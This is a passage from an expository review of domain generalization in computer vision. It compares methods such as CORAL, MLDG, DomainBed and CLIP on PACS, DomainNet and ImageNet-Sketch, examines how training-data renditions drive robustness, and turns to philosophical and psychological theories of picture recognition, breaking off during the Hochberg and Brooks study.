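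where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features in each style, C₁ and C₂ are their covariances (which record how much the features vary and which ones rise and fall together), and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one feature responds to fur and averages 0.8 on photos but 0.1 on cartoons. The difference adds 0.7² = 0.49 to the penalty. A feature that responds to pointed ears and averages 0.5 in both styles adds nothing, so training favors the ear feature. A related method, DANN, replaces the formula with a second network that learns to identify the style from the features, while the main network learns features that make the style hard to identify.

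Matching can also do harm if some classes are more common in one style than in another. If half the photos but only a tenth of the sketches showed horses, a useful horse feature would have different averages in the two styles, and the penalty would discourage it. A variant of DANN avoids this by matching the features separately for each class.

### Rehearsing a change of style

Meta-learning methods imitate the test during training. MLDG, as Boulton and Hall describe it, repeats these steps:

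1. It sets aside one of the three training styles, such as cartoons.
2. It calculates the error F(Θ) on the photos and paintings, where Θ stands for the network's internal numbers, and makes a trial adjustment that should reduce this error: Θ′ = Θ − α∇F(Θ).
3. It measures the adjusted network's error on the cartoons, G(Θ′).
4. It returns to the original Θ and changes it to reduce F(Θ) + βG(Θ′).

The numbers α and β control the size of the trial step and the weight of the rehearsal. For a small trial step,

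G(Θ′) ≈ G(Θ) − α ∇F(Θ) · ∇G(Θ).

The last term lowers the total most when the adjustment that helps with photos and paintings points in the same direction as the one that helps with cartoons. MLDG therefore favors changes that help with several styles at once. The sketches are used only in the final test. MetaReg, a more complex method, uses similar rehearsals to learn a penalty on the final layer.

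### Penalizing what local patches can predict

Wang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test a method called patch-wise adversarial regularization, or PAR. The early layers of a convolutional network describe an image as a grid, with a list of numbers for each small patch. PAR adds a side classifier that learns to name the object from the numbers for a single patch. The rest of the network learns to name the object correctly while making those numbers as useless as possible to the side classifier:

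loss = classification error − λ × (average error of the side classifier over all patches).

If a patch of fur is enough to identify a dog, the penalty is high, and the network can lower it by combining information from several patches. Wang and colleagues first train the network normally, then add the penalty.

Five more passes through the ImageNet photographs with this penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 12.04% to 13.06%. The new network recognized 1,617 sketches that the original had missed, but missed 1,098 that the original had recognized. Some of the gains fit the theory, such as an Afghan hound that AlexNet had labeled a mop and a stethoscope it had labeled a hook. The new errors included keyboards with missing keys labeled as crossword puzzles. Extra training alone would have changed some answers, so not all of these differences are due to the penalty.

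The gain may be small partly because PAR acts on the first layer, where the patches are tiny. It doesn't directly discourage a network from relying on larger local features, such as an eye or a beak.

The results on PACS look better. With PAR, AlexNet's average rose from 67.0% to 71.3%, and its accuracy on sketches rose from 54.0% to 62.6%. But the 67.0% comes from the original PACS paper, and Wang and colleagues put the improvement over AlexNet at only 2% in their text, presumably because their own AlexNet did better than the published one. A version of PAR that acts on the second layer reached 64.1% on sketches. It scored 64.6% when trained with the setup of a rival method based on solving jigsaw puzzles, a setup that includes grayscale augmentation. The rival scored 65.1%.

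### A final layer of random numbers

Boulton and Hall tested whether a much simpler change could match meta-learning. They set the weights in AlexNet's final layer to random numbers and kept them fixed while training the earlier layers in the ordinary way. This gives each class a fixed random direction, and the earlier layers learn to map every image of a dog, whether a photograph or a drawing, toward the dog direction. The final layer can't adapt to the peculiarities of the training styles.

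| | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary training | 61.2% | 65.7% | 88.1% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| AlexNet, random final layer | 60.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| MLDG | 66.2% | 66.9% | 88.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| MetaReg | 69.8% | 70.4% | 91.1% | 59.3% | 72.6% |

Boulton and Hall take this as evidence that the network's representation of objects, rather than the learning rule, limits performance. The experiment does suggest that MLDG's elaborate training procedure achieves little that a simple random layer can't. But MetaReg still scored 2.6 points higher, and the network with the random layer started from weights already trained on PACS, so extra training may explain part of its gain. All the methods also used AlexNet, so the experiment can't show that a better representation would solve the problem.

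The published scores are unreliable. Boulton and Hall list MLDG at 70.0% on PACS with AlexNet, while Wang and colleagues list it at 67.4%. This 2.6-point difference is as large as many of the gains reported for new methods.

### DomainBed, a comparison on equal terms

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven datasets, using a shared testbed called DomainBed. On PACS and DomainNet, every method used a ResNet-50 and the same augmentation, including crops, flips and color changes. For each test style, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the strength of a penalty, with each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

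Researchers still have to pick one of the 20 networks, and using the test style to pick it would leak information about the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing. The first was to pick the network that did best on spare images from the training styles. The second was to pick the settings that did best when they held out one training style at a time. The third, a deliberately unfair comparison, was to pick the network that did best on spare images from the test style.

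| Method | PACS, chosen on spare training-style images | PACS, chosen by holding out a training style | PACS, chosen on the test style | DomainNet, chosen on spare training-style images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 41.2% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 41.8% |
| MLDG | 84.8% | 82.4% | 86.8% | 41.8% |
| DANN | 84.6% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 38.4% |
| DANN, matched by class | 82.8% | 81.7% | 85.7% | 38.9% |
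| Invariant risk minimization | 84.4% | 82.9% | 84.6% | 35.7% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for features that let the same final layer work best in every style. None of the eight specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average over the seven datasets, however the researchers chose the networks. CORAL's 0.3-point lead on PACS is smaller than the standard error of 0.5 for ordinary training. How the researchers chose the networks mattered more than the method, since it moved ordinary training's score from 83.3% to 87.1%. A researcher who tuned a new method on the test style and compared it with a fairly tuned baseline could therefore report a false improvement.

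Ordinary training also beat the best earlier result on PACS, which was 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning, and point out that earlier methods might benefit from the same improvements. Their result shows that many reported gains were over a weak baseline, but it doesn't rule out that a specialized method could work.

At least one later method does beat ordinary training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists SWAD at 88.1% on PACS and 46.5% on DomainNet, compared with 85.5% and 40.9% for ordinary training. SWAD averages the network's weights over a stretch of training, which tends to produce a network that performs about as well when its weights change slightly. The method doesn't compare one style with another, so the most reliable improvement comes from a general technique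 rather than one designed for changes of style.

### What ImageNet weights give away

Nearly all these networks were trained on ImageNet before PACS, which is too small to train a large network from scratch. *Shape-Biased Domain Generalization via Shock Graph Embeddings* (Narayanan, Rajendran and Kimia, 2021) reports results without ImageNet training. Ordinary training of a ResNet-50 averaged 35.8% on PACS. A ResNet-18 reached 15.5%, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing, though better tuning would probably have helped. The best specialized method for image networks reached 47.0%, almost 40 points below ordinary training with ImageNet weights. The starting weights therefore matter far more than the choice of method.

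Narayanan and colleagues also tested a network that receives no colors or textures. Their program finds the contours in an image and reduces them to a shock graph, a skeleton that runs midway between neighboring contours. A small network then classifies the graph. It averaged 47.5% overall and 54.2% on sketches, where no image network trained from scratch exceeded 37.7%. It did worst on paintings, at 33.3%, probably because painted patterns add contours that have little to do with the object's shape. Explicit shape information evidently helps with sketches when training data is scarce, but it is far from a substitute for pretraining.

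ImageNet weights also compromise one of the four PACS tests, the one on photos, because the network has already trained on over a million photographs. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the other styles in two ways, either updating the whole network or updating only the final layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged.

| Test style | Final layer only | Whole network |
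|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Training on the other styles improved on the network's ImageNet features by 31 points for sketches, but not at all for photos. The network had already learned from ImageNet's photographs, so the photo test is nearly meaningless as a test of an unseen style. The sketch test still measures something the network learned from the other styles.

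### CLIP has already seen the held-out styles

With CLIP, even the sketch test measures little of a model's ability to generalize to new styles, because sketches, paintings and cartoons are common in the web images that such models train on. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of further training a CLIP model that had already been trained on 400 million captioned web images.

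| Further training | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary training | 85.2% | 50.5% |
| CORAL | 83.2% | 50.6% |
| SWAD | 92.4% | 57.9% |
| CLIPood | 96.8% | 63.6% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 97.2% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary training that includes the test style | 97.2% | 70.4% |

The best method scores 12 points higher on PACS than ordinary training, but only 0.2 points higher than CLIP with no further training. Ordinary training evidently makes the model lose much of its ability to recognize objects in the held-out styles. MIRO and CLIPood work largely by preventing this loss. MIRO keeps the features close to the original CLIP's, while CLIPood averages the new weights with the original ones and uses CLIP's text encoder to constrain the answers.

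Forcing features to look alike across styles can hurt a pretrained model's performance. CORAL, which does this, did worse than ordinary training on PACS. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that applying this constraint directly to CLIP did worse than ordinary training. They argue that CLIP needs information about style to retain what it learned in pretraining, and that only the final classification should ignore it.

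The best result on PACS already equals that of a model trained on the test style itself, which leaves no measurable room for a better method. *SHED* (2026) reports that CoOp, a widely used way of adapting CLIP that learns the text prompt from the training images, scores below unmodified CLIP on PACS. DomainNet leaves more room, since CLIPood scores almost seven points below the model trained on the test style.

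### Proposals to repair the test

Yu and colleagues recommend starting from weights learned without class labels, for example by matching altered versions of the same image. They also recommend testing each DomainNet network on two unseen styles instead of one, which makes it harder to tune a method to a particular style. When they reran ten methods this way with a ResNet-50, SWAD stayed first and ordinary training stayed sixth, but RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth.

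The differences between methods are smaller than these rankings suggest. Only 1.4 points separated fourth place from tenth. The new starting weights barely affected results on PACS, where ordinary training scored 84.1% instead of 85.5%. Without labels, a network can't learn ImageNet's class names, but it can still become familiar with photographs.

Teterwak and colleagues propose dividing the test images by how closely CLIP matches each one to its correct class name. Before any further training, they measure the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the name. They discard the images with the lowest similarity, many of which are mislabeled, and those with the highest, which often contain the class name as text. They split the rest into a well-matched group and a poorly matched group.

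On the poorly matched DomainNet images, CLIP without further training scored 26.3%, CLIPood 33.9% and the model trained on the test style 48.8%. On the corresponding PACS images, the figures were 81.4%, 87.2% and 92.9%. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining rather than learning new features that generalize. But CLIPood's gains on these images show that it learns something useful from the training styles. An image may also match poorly because the object is small or surrounded by other things, rather than because its style was absent from pretraining.

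Son and colleagues tried to remove what CLIP had learned from DomainNet. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could no longer distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%. The model seems to have become worse at recognizing DomainNet's images specifically, rather than sketches in general, so it is a poor substitute for a model that never trained on sketches.

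No protocol can keep a public test set unseen forever. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of domain generalization contradictory because researchers use the supposedly unknown style every time they test a new method on it.

### Adapting during the test

Test-time adaptation lets a model adjust its predictions as unlabeled test images arrive. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods. Some, such as TPT, make many altered copies of the test image, keep those that CLIP classifies most confidently, and adjust the text prompt to make their combined prediction more certain. Others, such as OnZeta, use a record of earlier test images to refine later predictions.

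| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 66.7% | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| TPT | 68.9% | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| ZERO | 68.9% | 76.7% | 47.7% |
| TPS | 70.3% | 79.3% | 50.3% |
| OnZeta | 71.1% | 75.5% | 52.1% |
| BCA | 68.1% | 75.3% | 35.8% |

ZERO takes a vote among the predictions for the confident copies without adjusting anything, and it does about as well as TPT. Most of TPT's benefit therefore seems to come from using several versions of the image rather than from learning during the test. TPS, which adjusts the text embedding of each class, had the highest score on ImageNet-R, and OnZeta had the highest on ImageNet-Sketch. Both also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by about four points, so a large part of their gain isn't specific to renditions. But BCA, which updates its estimate of each class during the test, lowered accuracy on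 sketches by more than ten points.

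## Does more training data teach abstraction, or only supply more drawings?

Most of the improvement since 2020 seems to come from the drawings, paintings and other renditions in newer training sets. Adding only photographs helps much less. But models do transfer some of what they learn from one medium to another, and they usually transfer more after training on several media.

### Current scores

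The best models now have little room left to improve on ImageNet-R. *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists zero-shot accuracy of 96.6% on ImageNet-R and 77.4% on ImageNet-Sketch for the largest version of Google's SigLIP 2, and 96.5% and 76.5% for the largest Perception Encoder, a CLIP-style model from Meta. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller versions of both and reports 95.8% and 76.0% for SigLIP 2 and 95.3% and 73.5% for the Perception Encoder. The top scores have barely changed since 2022, when Google's CoCa reached 96.5% and 77.6%. The largest SigLIP 2 scores 85.0% on ImageNet photographs, 7.6 points higher than on sketches, whereas the gap for the original ResNet-50 was 52 points.

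Detectors have improved too. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a detector that scores 66.4 on COCO-O, which consists mostly of renditions, and 65.6 on ordinary COCO photographs. The older detector with a ResNet-50 scored 16.4 on COCO-O and 37.4 on COCO. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as how crowded the scenes are, so the new detector doesn't necessarily recognize drawings better than photographs.

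### More photographs, larger networks and Instagram

The first results on ImageNet-R already suggested that the kind of training image mattered more than the number. Hendrycks and colleagues reported these error rates in 2020:

| Model | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50, with ten times as many labeled photographs | 62.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 57.5% |
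| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram images | 24.2% |

Training on ten times as many labeled photographs reduced the error by only 1.1 points. The extra photographs came from the full ImageNet database, which has almost 22,000 classes, so most showed objects that the test doesn't include. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ten times as many photographs of the tested objects, such as lighthouses.

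Using a larger network helped more, and larger networks still do better. The three sizes of Perception Encoder, from smallest to largest, score 88.7%, 95.2% and 96.5% on ImageNet-R, and 66.1%, 73.4% and 76.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. All three learned from the same 5.4 billion captioned images. However, the larger versions process higher-resolution images, and the two smaller ones had extra training to imitate the largest, so size may not explain the whole difference.

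Pretraining on Instagram images cut the error of a ResNeXt-101 by 33 points. But the Instagram collection was far larger than ImageNet and also included renditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the number of images.

The few renditions in ImageNet make little difference to accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a classifier to select about a million clearly photographic images from ImageNet's training set. They trained some ResNet-50 networks on these images and others on random ImageNet samples of the same size, and found no significant difference in accuracy on any test.

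### Captions, quantity or content?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its use of captions, its training objective, and the number and source of its training images. Any of these could explain its higher accuracy on renditions.

Fang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these factors in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They collected the original titles, tags and descriptions of ImageNet photographs, so that a CLIP model could learn from the same kind of images as an ordinary classifier. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues summarize the results, models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their results on ordinary photographs predict), whether or not they learned from captions. Effective robustness depended on where the images came from, and the number of images made little difference.

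Captions are evidently not necessary for high accuracy on renditions. The model in *DINOv3* learned from images without captions or labels. A simple classifier trained on its features, using ImageNet photographs, scored 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 71.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, tested the same way, both scored 92.2% on ImageNet-R and about 72% on ImageNet-Sketch. But DINOv3's result isn't evidence of transfer from photographs if its training images included drawings, as large web collections usually do.

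Fang and colleagues didn't identify which property of the web images made the difference. Web photographs might show objects from more angles and in more settings than ImageNet does. Or CLIP might do well on drawings just because it trained on millions of them.

### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP depends on training images that closely resemble the test images. They had reason to suspect it does, since about 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned web images, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognized 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the collection and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

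This correlation doesn't prove that the matches helped. A typical drawing of a cat may be both common on the web and easy to recognize. The researchers therefore removed the close matches and trained CLIP again:

1. They took LAION-200M, a version of the collection without duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings from an existing CLIP model.
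3. They removed every web image that was more similar to the drawing than that.

If *s* is the similarity between two images, they removed a web image *x* whenever

*s*(*t*, *x*) > max *s*(*t*, *z*)

for any test drawing *t*, where the maximum is over all ImageNet images *z*. Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a drawing of a lighthouse has a similarity of 0.6 (the numbers are invented). A web drawing of a lighthouse with a similarity of 0.8 would go, while a drawing of a windmill with a similarity of 0.5 would stay. After the pruning, the web collection had no closer matches to the test drawings than ImageNet did.

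The rule removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, but only from 68.7% to 68.3% on ImageNet photographs. A model trained on ImageNet alone with that accuracy on photographs would be expected to recognize about 14% of the sketches. CLIP originally exceeded this figure by 36 points, and the close matches explain about 5 of them.

The results for ImageNet-R were similar. Removing the 5.7 million training images closest to that test set lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. After removal of the closest matches to six test sets at once, 12.4 million images in all, CLIP still scored 67.9% on ImageNet-R and 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

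They concluded that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalize better. But they pointed out that the pruned collection still contained sketches of other animals and objects. A model trained on it could therefore learn from many drawings, even without a very close match for a particular drawing of a dog.

### Removing renditions as a class

A year later, an overlapping team removed renditions from the training data altogether. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the classifiers from their study of contaminated test sets to extract about 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and about 16 million renditions (LAION-Rendition) from LAION-200M. They left out images that the classifiers couldn't assign with confidence.

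They then trained the same small CLIP architecture from scratch on each of several sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned versions of five photographic test sets and seven rendition test sets.

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million photographs swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
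| LAION-Natural, with 16 million photographs swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The photo-trained model was slightly better on photographs than the model trained on a random sample, so its low accuracy on renditions isn't due to a generally poor training set.

The swaps are the more informative comparison. A random sample contains renditions, but also many images that LAION-Natural leaves out for other reasons, such as collages, pictures of text and photographs of tattooed arms, and any of these could have helped. The swaps replaced photographs only with clear renditions. Accuracy on renditions more than doubled, while accuracy on photographs fell by about one point.

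Even the swaps don't control for the kinds of object in the two collections. If people tend to draw the objects that appear in the rendition tests, LAION-Rendition would supply more examples of those objects as well as more drawings.

The random sample probably contained only 4.5 to 8 million renditions, but it did almost as well as the set with 13 million. This may mean that additional renditions help less and less. The mixed images in the random sample may also have helped, and the researchers think those that combine photographic and drawn elements probably did.

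Photographs still taught the model something about renditions, since its accuracy of 17.8% was far above chance. In another experiment, the researchers gradually added renditions to photo collections of different sizes. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition tests. The photographs had apparently taught them features that became more useful once they had seen some renditions. Image for image, though, renditions helped much more than photographs.

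The researchers also looked for the mixture that gives the best overall accuracy, but their paper reports it inconsistently. In the text, they recommend one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per photograph. Both ranges include equal numbers of each.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments removed different sets of training images, so their results don't necessarily conflict. One removed the images most similar to the test sketches and found a small effect, while the other removed renditions and found a large one.

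Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the collection pruned for all six tests and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. More than 11 million renditions remained. A model trained on this collection could therefore have learned how artists use outlines, flat colors and simplified shapes from drawings that were not especially similar to any test image.

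If a model is tested on a drawing of a penguin and its training data has no close match, it can still combine what it learned about penguins from photographs with what it learned about drawings from sketches of ducks and owls. If the training data contains no drawings, the model can rely only on the photographs. The first experiment suggests that CLIP often doesn't need close matches, and the second suggests that it has much more trouble without training examples in the same medium as the test image.

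Recognizing a new combination of a known class and a known style is called compositional generalization. The pruning experiment can't show that this explains CLIP's remaining accuracy, because the pruning rule didn't remove every drawing of a given class. An unusual drawing of a penguin could have stayed in the training set if it was less similar to the test drawings than an ImageNet photograph was. A test of compositional generalization has to control which classes appear in which styles in the training set.

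### Training on some classes in some styles

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with DomainNet. They chose 15 of its 345 classes, including lions, penguins, candles and saxophones, and tested every model on these. For training, they began with captioned photographs, mostly from ImageNet, and added DomainNet's other styles in different combinations.

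The table shows accuracy on the 15 classes in each test style. "Other styles" means every DomainNet style except the one being tested, always with all 345 classes.

| Training images | Sketch | Clipart | Painting | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 20.3% | 34.1% | 0.8% |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1% | 27.4% | 33.8% | 4.8% |
| Photographs and the test style, except the 15 classes | 19.2% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 2.0% |
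| Photographs, other styles and the test style, except the 15 classes | 28.1% | 27.6% | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| The same, with the 15 classes included | 44.3% | 36.6% | 41.8% | 51.5% |

Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the models had not trained on DomainNet's sketches. This is evidence that training on several media can help a model recognize objects in another. But the model that had trained on sketches of the 15 classes reached 44.3%, so the added styles closed less than half of the gap.

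The benefit also depended on which styles the researchers added. Clipart and paintings helped most with recognizing sketches, while infographics and quickdraw drawings helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches, in turn, helped most with recognizing clipart. Sketches and clipart both use clear outlines and simplified shapes, so part of the improvement may come from this resemblance rather than from a general ability to handle new media.

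Variety in the training data didn't help with paintings, perhaps because many paintings have nearly as much detail as photographs. A model trained on photographs already recognized 34.1% of the paintings.

#### How sketches of some classes can hurt others

Contrary to what one would expect, a model trained on sketches of 330 classes did slightly worse on sketches of the other 15 than a model that had never trained on sketches, scoring 28.1% instead of 30.1%. The difference is small and could be due to chance, since the experiment used only three models of each kind. But an ordinary classifier showed a larger drop, from 27.4% to 22.2%.

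Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models were learning a shortcut. All the sketches in training belonged to the 330 classes, so a model could learn that sketches only show those classes. It might then label a sketched candle "lighthouse" because its training data included many sketches of lighthouses but showed candles only in other styles. Being familiar with sketches would make this mistake more likely.

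To test the idea, they replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes that were not among the possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 held-out classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles. The models could still learn how sketches look, but associating sketches with particular classes no longer pushed them towards a wrong answer.

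The new drawings also came from a different collection and covered different objects, so they might have helped for other reasons. To test this, the researchers kept the ImageNet-Sketch drawings and gradually removed the DomainNet sketches of competing classes. With a few exceptions, accuracy rose as the number of competing classes fell. This supports their explanation, because the models improved despite having fewer classes of DomainNet sketches to learn from.

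Without the competing sketches, the model closed about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone (19.5%) and training on sketches of the 15 classes (44.3%). Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalization could also explain why CLIP did so well after the similarity pruning, but say this needs further study.

The finding suggests that more drawings may not always help. If a web collection has many sketches of cats and hardly any of lynxes, a model trained on it may tend to mislabel a sketched lynx as a cat, even if it can tell the two apart in photographs.

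#### Why quickdraw failed

Almost nothing transferred to quickdraw. Even after training on doodles of the other 330 classes, the model recognized only 1.7% of the doodles of the 15 held-out classes. It recognized 50.7% of the doodles of classes whose doodles it had trained on, so it could learn from such drawings, but it couldn't combine that knowledge with what it had learned about the held-out classes in other styles.

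The captions were one possible cause. Half named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat", which might have led the model to represent doodles separately from other images. The researchers trained another model with neutral captions such as "an image of a cat". Its embeddings of doodles were closer to those of other images, but its accuracy on the held-out classes was only 0.7%.

They then compared the internal units that contributed most to the model's answers and the connections between those units. For a given class, doodles shared fewer of these units with other styles than the other styles shared with each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks of connected units had an average similarity of 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles.

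This fits the idea that the model processes doodles partly through a separate mechanism. That mechanism could learn that a certain scribble means "cat" without connecting it to photographs of cats, so it wouldn't help with a class it wasn't trained on. But the comparison doesn't show that separate processing caused the failure, because doodles also leave out much of the information in other pictures, which could explain both the low similarity and the poor transfer.

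#### Captions help a little

The researchers repeated the main experiment with ordinary classifiers, which learned from class labels instead of captions. Training on other styles raised their accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%, about as large a gain as CLIP's. CLIP was usually somewhat more accurate, but after training on the other styles, the classifiers scored 30.8% on clipart and CLIP scored 27.4%. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the content of the training data matters more than whether the model learns from language.

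### Does the result hold for the largest models?

All these experiments used much less data than today's best models train on. LAION-Natural has 57 million images, while the Perception Encoder trained on 5.4 billion, about 95 times as many. The CLIP models in the LAION experiments were also small.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues give several reasons to expect the same pattern at larger scales. They compared models trained on 4 million to 57 million photographs with models trained on random samples of the same size. On most of the rendition tests, the photo-trained models were about 0.4 times as accurate as the others, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the training sets grew. They also cite earlier work, including a study by Fang and colleagues, which found that effective robustness depends on the kind of training data rather than its size or the type of network.

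The constant ratio means that more photographs improved accuracy on renditions, but roughly in proportion to the improvement from mixed web data. If the ratio also held for a model that scores 96% on ImageNet-R, a counterpart trained only on photographs would score about 38%, close to the original ResNet-50's 36%. If photo-trained models keep improving after the others approach 100%, the ratio will have to rise, and this estimate is too low.

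The classifiers that separated photographs from renditions made mistakes. In a test sample, about 5% of the images they accepted as photographs were something else. Any renditions among these would have helped the photo-trained model, so this kind of mistake can't explain its low result of 17.8%. Trained on photographs alone, the model might have done even worse.

Strict filtering could also have had the opposite effect. The classifier rejected more than half of the genuine photographs, and the researchers had defined photographs by their fine-grained texture. LAION-Natural may therefore contain unusually few silhouettes, blurry pictures and other photographs with little texture. Such photographs might have taught a model to rely more on shape. The photo-trained model's good results on ordinary photographs don't rule this out, because those photographs also have plenty of texture.

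The DomainNet experiment tested only 15 classes, and its main results come from a ResNet-50. With a small vision transformer, adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 5.9% to only 8.2%. The gain was also small when Kempf and colleagues started with CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. A model trained mainly on CC12M recognized 48.3% of the sketches, and adding the other styles raised this to 51.2%. But CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, so even the model without the added styles had trained on such images.

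Son and colleagues call for harder tests that approximate the unfamiliar images web-trained models may encounter in the real world. *LAION-C* (2025) is one new benchmark made for web-scale vision models. A new test can measure how well such models handle unfamiliar images, but not how well they would have recognized drawings if they had never been trained on any. Measuring that would require training a large model on billions of images with the renditions removed.

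## Do people have to learn to recognize pictures?

People can recognize familiar objects in photographs and simple line drawings without being taught. Other skills, such as judging depth in a drawing or making sense of a photograph reduced to black and white patches, develop later or depend more on experience. The evidence comes from a child whose parents kept pictures away from him, from communities with few pictures, and from infants and animals.

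### Convention or resemblance?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that pictures represent things by convention, as words do. On this view, a drawing stands for a lighthouse because it belongs to a system of symbols, and its connection to the lighthouse is as arbitrary as that of the word "lighthouse". Pictures differ from words mainly in that a small change, such as thickening a line, can alter what a picture represents, while a word means the same in any handwriting.

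The rival view is that pictures resemble what they depict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) describes Goodman's objections to it. A sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter doesn't represent the portrait. A copy of the portrait resembles the original painting more closely than it resembles the sitter, yet it depicts the sitter. Defenders reply that resemblance only has to explain what makes the portrait a picture rather than a written description, not why it stands for a particular person.

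According to the philosopher John Hyman, a picture resembles an object in that a shape on the picture's surface matches the outline the object presents from a certain viewpoint. A round coin seen at an angle has an elliptical outline, so an ellipse can depict it. Someone who can recognize a cat by its outline can therefore recognize a cat in a silhouette. Critics object that the shape and the outline don't always match, and that the match depends on features of human vision that the theory leaves out.

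Goodman's theory has trouble explaining how easily people understand new pictures. Another philosopher, Richard Wollheim, pointed out that someone who can recognize a picture of a cat, and who knows what dogs look like, can also recognize a picture of a dog. Knowing the French word "chat" doesn't help anyone understand "chien". This doesn't refute Goodman, because guitar tablature is a convention and its readers can also work out new cases. But tablature has rules that a teacher can state, and Goodman never gave an example of a rule that connects pictures with objects.

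The psychologist James Gibson took nearly the opposite position. In an unpublished manuscript, *The Development of Graphic Activity in the Child*, Gibson and Yonas (1967) argue that the light from a picture often has much the same structure as the light from the object, and that a child's vision is already attuned to this structure. Children don't have to learn a code to understand pictures, as they do to read. They do have to learn to notice fine differences, both in pictures and in the real world.

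The art historian Ernst Gombrich took a position between these two. Like Goodman, he denied that anyone has an "innocent eye", because what people see depends on their experience and interests. He thought viewers project a guess onto a picture and keep it if it fits, as when they see an ambiguous drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. But he also wrote that realistic pictures come close to illusion, which would make little sense if any set of marks could serve as well as any other.

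Goodman's and Gibson's theories are partly about what representation is, so an experiment can't fully decide between them. But they suggest different predictions about someone who has never been taught to understand pictures. In *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, Hertzmann (2020) takes Goodman's view to imply that people learn to recognize pictures entirely through culture. If so, this person shouldn't recognize a drawing of a shoe, whereas Gibson's theory implies that they should.

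### A child raised without picture lessons

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, tested a boy who had learned all his words from toys and other solid objects. His parents never told him what a picture showed or let him overhear anyone naming one, and they generally kept pictures out of his reach.

By 19 months he had begun to look for pictures himself. He saw a horse on a television in the next room and shouted "dog". He also pointed at a decal of babies on his high chair and said "baby". His parents couldn't have avoided responding to such remarks for much longer, so the researchers began the test.

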